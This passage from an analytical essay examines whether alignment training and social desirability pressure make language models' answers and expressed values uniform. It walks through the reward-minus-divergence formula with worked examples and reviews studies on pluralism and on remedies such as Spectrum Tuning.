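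|---|---|---|---|
| It paid well | 40% | 75% | 10% |
| The work sounded interesting | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| She wanted to help others | 15% | 3% | 58% |
| A friend suggested it | 15% | 2% | 2% |

Average similarity could be about the same for both models, so to tell them apart, researchers could ask one group of people the question and have another group rate how admirable each answer is. They could then check whether the answers models overuse are the ones people admire, after allowing for how common each answer is among people. The same ratings would show whether reward models prefer the more admirable of two equally good answers, which Jiang and colleagues didn't test.

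In a further experiment, researchers could tell the model that someone will judge its character by its answer. If the answers then became more admirable and more alike, social desirability bias would be reducing their variety. If only the river metaphors and other conventional phrases stayed as frequent as before, something else would have to explain them.

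## The argument that too much stress on desirability makes models uniform

Training could make models more uniform, even if social desirability bias doesn't explain why they repeat themselves today. In their review of LLM psychometrics, Ye and colleagues accept that tuning models for social desirability is important, but warn that overemphasis "risks producing homogeneous models that lack diverse perspectives" and fail users whose needs vary.

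The warning is about training, not testing. Matched pairs or disguised items change what researchers learn about a model but leave the model as it was, so correcting a biased questionnaire can't make models more alike. Ye and colleagues give the warning one sentence and cite no study for it. Spelled out, it rests on four claims:

- Training rewards answers that people approve of.
- Different developers reward similar answers.
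- The range of values that models express therefore shrinks.
- Users are worse off as a result.

Alignment training rewards preferred answers by definition, so the argument depends on the other three claims. For example, if developers rewarded different answers, each model could give a narrower range of answers while the models became less alike.

### How a reward can narrow a model's answers

A standard form of alignment training adjusts the model to maximize

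- average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The reward is a score for each answer, often from a reward model. The divergence is zero if the model still gives every answer as often as it did at the start, and it grows as the model changes. The number β sets the price of changing. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a proof that the best possible result gives each answer the weight

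- starting share × exp(reward / β)

Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights turns it into a share. Suppose someone asks a model to describe a good Saturday, and the model has three possible answers. The starting shares and rewards are invented.

| Answer | Starting share | Reward | Share if β = 1 | Share if β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a neighbor | 60% | 1 | 73% | 93% |
| Learning something new | 30% | 0.5 | 22% | 6% |
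| Sleeping late and eating well | 10% | 0 | 4.5% | 0.3% |

If β is 1, the weights are 0.6 × 2.72 = 1.63, 0.3 × 1.65 = 0.49 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which add up to about 2.23. The first answer's share rises from 60% to 1.63 / 2.23, or 73%. If β is 0.25, the pleasure-seeking answer's share falls from one in ten to about one in 350.

The penalty preserves the rarer answers. With β at 1, a model that always recommended helping a neighbor would raise its average reward from 0.75 to 1, but subtracting its divergence of 0.51 would leave a total of 0.49. The mixture in the table has an average reward of 0.84 and a penalty of 0.04, for a total of 0.80. As β approaches zero, the penalty disappears and the probability of the answer with the highest reward approaches 1. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) shows this in a derivation for image models that also applies to text.

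In the formula, "overemphasis" means that rewards are too large relative to β. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so making every reward four times larger has the same effect as cutting β from 1 to 0.25. Either change makes a slight preference among raters affect the model much more.

Narrowing isn't inevitable, though. If all three answers earned the same reward, their shares wouldn't change. If raters preferred the rarest answer, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, a β of 1 would produce shares of 44%, 36% and 20%, which is more even than at the start. With a β of 0.25, the same rewards would give sleeping late a 66% share. Two developers with opposite preferences would therefore produce very different models, so the warning holds only if developers reward similar answers.

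Real training may narrow answers more than the formula implies. When several answers tie for the highest reward, the formula's ideal result keeps them in their starting proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real model often can't represent this ideal exactly, and that a small β then pushes it toward fewer and fewer of the acceptable answers. This prediction is qualitative, but it means that a model could become repetitive even if raters have no favorite among the good answers.

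### Whether alignment training narrows the range in practice

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, compared pretrained models with aligned versions on world opinion surveys and a personality inventory. In 23 of 24 comparisons, the aligned version's distribution of answers was farther from people's, and its answers were generally concentrated on fewer options. The exception was GPT-3 on the personality inventory, where the researchers couldn't confirm that one model was the aligned version of the other.

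The result has held up in newer models. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with three of them on seven datasets. Instruction tuning moved the model farther from the target distribution in 20 of 21 cases. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence (0 is a perfect match) before and after tuning for three of the datasets.

| Dataset | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
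|---|---|---|---|
| World opinion surveys | 0.094 → 0.270 | 0.088 → 0.274 | 0.108 → 0.163 |
| Personality inventory | 0.126 → 0.347 | 0.093 → 0.405 | 0.087 → 0.131 |
| Random draws from an urn | 0.071 → 0.185 | 0.059 → 0.198 | 0.124 → 0.086 |

No draw from the urn is more socially approved than another, yet Gemma and Qwen still became much worse at matching the correct proportions. Part of the narrowing therefore comes from something more general than a preference for admirable values, perhaps a tendency to settle on one answer.

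That habit hurts predictions when people disagree. *SimBench* (2025) compared how well 13 pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions predicted human answers. Tuning improved predictions when most people agreed, but the benefit shrank as disagreement grew and vanished at about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means answers are spread evenly over all the options.

The effect also appears in free text. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) had Qwen3 14B answer 200 questions ten times each, and grouped answers with similar wording. The pretrained model's ten answers fell into 9.26 groups on average and the tuned model's into 3.58. The paper attributes the drop to alignment suppressing real diversity in favor of "safe" answers. But the questions come from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so the tuned model's answers may be more alike partly because it makes fewer different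 mistakes.

Style may account for more of the uniformity than desirability does. In *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), a pretrained Llama 3 model wrote most of each answer, and a small tuned model supplied a single word wherever the larger model's prediction of the next word was uncertain. A few such words, like the "Sure" that often opens an assistant's answer, were enough to make the rest of the text about as predictable as a tuned model's. If learning to sound like an assistant is enough to narrow a model's output, the narrowing can happen without raters disapproving of any particular value.

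Removing alignment doesn't reliably restore the variety either. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that ordinary statistical models, which have no alignment training, also predicted too narrow a range of survey answers. It then compared language models with versions whose safety alignment had been removed. Alignment seemed to help OpenAI's gpt-oss on sensitive political questions, but it may have distorted the predictions of Google's Gemma 3.

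Alignment training therefore usually makes a model's repeated answers more alike. The evidence is much weaker that social approval is the main reason.

### Whether different models end up with the same values

Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, measured the values of 44 models with material closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire. They took 104 questions from chatbot users, an advice column and a Reddit forum about personal conflicts, and had GPT-4o write five different answers to each. About 46 people rated each answer on how similar it was to their own thoughts and completed a Schwartz values questionnaire. An answer became a test item for tradition, for example, if people who scored high on tradition tended to identify with it. The models then rated the answers in the same way.

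Most models gave high priority to benevolence, security and self-direction, and low priority to power, achievement and tradition. Han and colleagues think this likely comes from training that promotes ethical or socially desirable answers. But they didn't compare the models with pretrained versions, so they couldn't test that explanation.

Models can also share an order of priorities without being uniform. People in most countries rank benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, but they don't all think alike. Some of the test items are doubtful. The researchers checked 520 answers against ten values and kept correlations above 0.3 in either direction, which gave 549 links. With 46 raters per answer, more than 200 of the 5,200 possible links could pass that threshold by chance.

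In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach a stronger conclusion from a larger comparison. They put 242 World Values Survey questions to 106 models, asking each question in 625 situations that varied the economy, social norms, risks to the community and social hierarchy. They converted the answers into scores on the ten Schwartz values and compared them with the scores of about 95,000 people.

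Most models were farther from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. In 11 of 21 representative models, the answers also varied less than those of any national population. Zhang and colleagues conclude that advanced models converge on a narrow, idealized set of values instead of reflecting human diversity.

Comparing the spreads isn't quite fair, because it again compares many answers from one model with single answers from many people. One person's answers to the survey in 625 imagined situations would probably also vary less than a nation's. A national population is the right standard only for a model that is supposed to represent such a population.

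The published distances are also evidence that models are not all alike. Tencent's Hunyuan 7B was 0.41 from the average person and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.51, so the two must be at least 1.1 apart. The two most different countries were 0.484 apart. If both figures refer to the same ten-value space, as they appear to, these two models differ more than twice as much as those countries.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that training pushes models toward the values that people frame most positively. But most leading models resembled a group of about a tenth of human respondents, who scored high on stimulation, power and self-direction. It would be odd for social approval to favor power, and *Value Portrait* found that models give power low priority. Hedonism was among the top three values for 11 of the 22 models in the published table, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training has taught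 models to hide it.

The conversion to Schwartz values may be at fault. By this measure, power ranks second for the whole human sample, although people usually rank it near the bottom on Schwartz's own questionnaire. The World Values Survey wasn't designed to measure his ten values, so the researchers had to decide which questions counted toward each.

The study's comparisons of models before and after instruction tuning are more useful. In Bloom, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, tuning made each model's values more concentrated, but the direction of the change varied with the developer's training recipe. The study therefore gives clearer support to the claim that training narrows a model's values than to the claim that all developers push their models toward the same values.

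In ValueLex, the sentence-completion study, Biedma and colleagues report that instruction tuning increases conformity but that alignment "diversifies values further". This seems to contradict both claims, but it describes scores on three broad values, not how many different views a model expresses. A model can score differently on competence and integrity and still give nearly the same answer every time. In the study's word lists, trained models used far fewer different words for their values than pretrained ones did.

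### Three kinds of pluralism

How much narrowing matters depends on which kind of variety users need. In their 2024 paper, Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralism:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
- A steerable model faithfully adopts a particular perspective on request.
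- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Suppose 70% of a town supports a new road and 30% opposes it. When asked whether to build the road, an Overton-pluralistic model explains both positions every time. A steerable model argues against the road when a user asks for an opponent's view. A distributionally pluralistic model supports the road in about 70 of 100 conversations and opposes it in the rest.

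Different kinds of pluralism can conflict. A model that always explains both positions gives nearly the same answer in every conversation, so its answers look uniform when compared. But each user sees more views than they would from a distributionally pluralistic model.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found this trade-off in Llama 2 7B. They asked the pretrained and chat versions 434 questions about controversial topics, five times each. The similarity of repeated answers, measured by shared words, was 0.17 for the pretrained version and 0.36 for the chat version. But the chat version's answers were also longer, averaging 412 words instead of 37, and many more of them presented both sides. The researchers used GPT-4 to compare the two versions, and it rated what the chat version left out as mostly unhelpful.

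This is good evidence that counting differences between answers can exaggerate the loss of perspectives. A weakness is that the judge, GPT-4, has had alignment training itself. If that training led it to undervalue less approved views, it would rate their disappearance as a minor loss. Presenting more views isn't always better. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen range can create false balance, and that readers' preference for confident answers may make models less likely to show a range at all.

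Alignment training damages distributional pluralism more clearly than it damages other kinds. This matters a great deal for simulated survey respondents, whose answers are useful only if they vary as people's do. It matters much less to someone who asks one question about a career change, because they don't want a random draw from public opinion.

Instruction tuning has a mixed effect on steerability. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen and colleagues tested whether models could adapt to examples in the prompt, such as a person's earlier survey answers. Instruction tuning made predictions significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only seven. It seldom hurt performance on tests of general ability that also supplied examples.

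Tuning mostly harms the model's ability to estimate how likely other answers are. When Gemma predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, tuning reduced its accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4% but made it far too confident. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 1.5 percentage points to 22.

Direct instructions can work better than examples. Zhang and colleagues tried to shift ten values in each of two small models, and counted a shift as successful if it was comparable to typical differences between countries. Prompts were enough for 12 of the 20 combinations of value and model, and for 17 of 20 on a second dataset. Tradition was the only value that prompts failed to shift in either model on either dataset.

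A model that changes its answers on request may still misrepresent the people it imitates. When Han and colleagues had GPT-4o answer *Value Portrait* as people with different political views, the left-wing persona scored 0.74 points higher on hedonism than the right-wing one. In a survey of Europeans, the difference was 0.03. The male persona scored 0.58 points higher on tradition than the female one, but in the survey women scored slightly higher. Users who ask for another group's perspective may therefore get a stereotype of it.

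### Why a developer may want one character

Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that describe the character and conduct they want from their models. They have good reasons to want the same character in every conversation. Companies that build products on these models need to know how they will behave, and a user who asks about a medicine twice should get equally honest answers both times.

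Matching human variety would be a bad goal for such traits. If 5% of people would lie to a customer to avoid paying a refund, a distributionally pluralistic support agent would lie in 5% of cases. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that a model matching a population would repeat common opinions even when they are harmful, and that variation isn't desirable where a model's behavior has to be tightly controlled, as in customer support.

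Ye and colleagues describe a related disagreement elsewhere in the review. Researchers who value consistency treat persona prompts as attacks that a well-aligned model should withstand, while advocates of pluralism treat the ability to take on different profiles as a feature. Both can be right about different traits. A model can stay honest while it argues for and against a tax, and it can play a liar in a story without lying to the user.

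Developers could each give their model one character without all choosing the same one. A cautious, formal model and a playful, blunt one could both be honest. If each behaved consistently, users would have little variety within a model but a real choice between models. Competition might encourage such differences, or it might lead every company to copy whatever most raters like. The large distances in Zhang and colleagues' table fit the first outcome, while the 44 models' shared priorities fit copying.

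A uniform default is also less of a problem if users can easily change it. But most people never ask a chatbot for another perspective, and they may not know which one is missing.

### Harmful traits and traits that are merely less admired

Training should treat two kinds of "undesirable" trait differently. Some, such as a willingness to deceive or threaten people, are harmful. Others, such as introversion, respect for tradition and enjoyment of pleasure, are harmless, even if raters tend to prefer their opposites. Hardly anyone would count the loss of deceit as a loss of diversity, so the warning about uniformity applies only to the harmless traits.

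The training formula can reflect this difference if the rewards do. Suppose two harmless answers start with shares of 60% and 30% and a harmful one starts with 10%, and raters give each harmless answer a reward of 1 and the harmful one 0. With β at 0.25, the shares become about 67%, 33% and 0.2%. Training nearly eliminates the harmful answer but keeps the two-to-one ratio between the harmless ones. If raters also mark down the second answer because they like it a little less, its share falls to 6%, as in the first example.

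Strong pressure against harm therefore doesn't have to produce a uniform model. The danger comes from a single score that mixes harm with taste. Rewards learned from choices between two answers can hide this mixing, because a choice doesn't record how strongly the rater feels. An answer that 70% of raters like slightly better will usually earn the higher reward, even if the other 30% strongly prefer the alternative and nobody thinks either is harmful. Sorensen and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that training on average preferences treats differences between people as noise.

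Of the three harmless examples, the warning is best supported for tradition. Tradition was among the lowest priorities in *Value Portrait*, and prompts couldn't shift it enough in Zhang and colleagues' small models. Such a model might poorly serve a user who wants advice that gives weight to religious custom or family duty, but neither study tested this with users.

There is less reason to worry about extraversion and hedonism. GPT-5 rated itself slightly less extraverted than the average person, so training hasn't made every model describe itself as outgoing. Hedonism ranks high or low depending on the test. In earlier work by Ye and colleagues, people who compared answers showed no dislike of it.

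### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to raise β, which keeps the model closer to where it started. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that without the divergence penalty, variety kept declining during training. The penalty preserved some variety but lowered accuracy on the training tasks. It helped only if the starting model was reasonably capable.

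The penalty can greatly reduce the number of problems a model solves. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a very small model with several strengths of penalty and compared the results with those of replay, which retrains the model on different correct solutions it found earlier. With β at 0.3, the model solved only 21% of the problems in a mathematics task within eight attempts, compared with 82% for replay. On a planning task, the same penalty did slightly better than replay (83% against 80%) and preserved much more variety. Replay would be harder to use for values because someone would have to decide which views count as correct.

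Another approach, from *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), changes the objective by dividing each reward by how often the model already gives that answer, so frequent answers earn less. Each answer's share should then be proportional to its reward. In the Saturday example, helping a neighbor would make up 67% of answers, learning something new 33%, and sleeping late none, because its reward was zero. This method keeps a small preference from making one answer dominate almost completely, but it can't preserve an answer that raters give no credit.

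*Spectrum Tuning* offers a remedy as well as a test. Sorensen and colleagues further trained pretrained models on collections of varied answers, including individuals' survey responses, poems and random numbers. The model received a description of the task and then predicted a series of answers arranged in random order. Because many different answers could come next, it did best by giving each a probability that matched how often it was likely to occur.

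The trained models matched human and other target distributions better than their pretrained versions did in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. On 22 tasks with many valid answers, the ordinary tuned Gemma gave about six different valid answers in 100 attempts, compared with about 40 after Spectrum Tuning. This is the most direct evidence that narrowing makes a model less useful to someone who wants ideas.

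Spectrum-tuned models generally did worse than ordinary tuned models on standard tests of ability, and they often ignored specific requests, such as to answer in five words. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the single best answer and giving a wide range of answers may conflict so deeply that developers need a separate model for each. They also leave open whether companies can offer highly steerable models and still keep their safety restrictions.

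Two newer projects aim at particular kinds of pluralism. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) trains a model on the distribution of people's answers to each question about values. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present several perspectives in a single answer, whereas an earlier system needed a set of community-specific models and another model to summarize them. Training can't determine which population the first method should match or which views the second should present as reasonable, so someone has to decide.

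Prompts avoid the expense of retraining, but they can change values they don't target. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) reports that steering one value, with a prompt or by adjusting internal features, also changes others. In *Value Portrait*, an instruction to value benevolence raised GPT-4o's benevolence score by only 0.11 points but its security score by 1.08, so a user who asked for a kinder adviser would mostly have got a more cautious one. Benevolence may have had little room to rise, since models already rate it highly.
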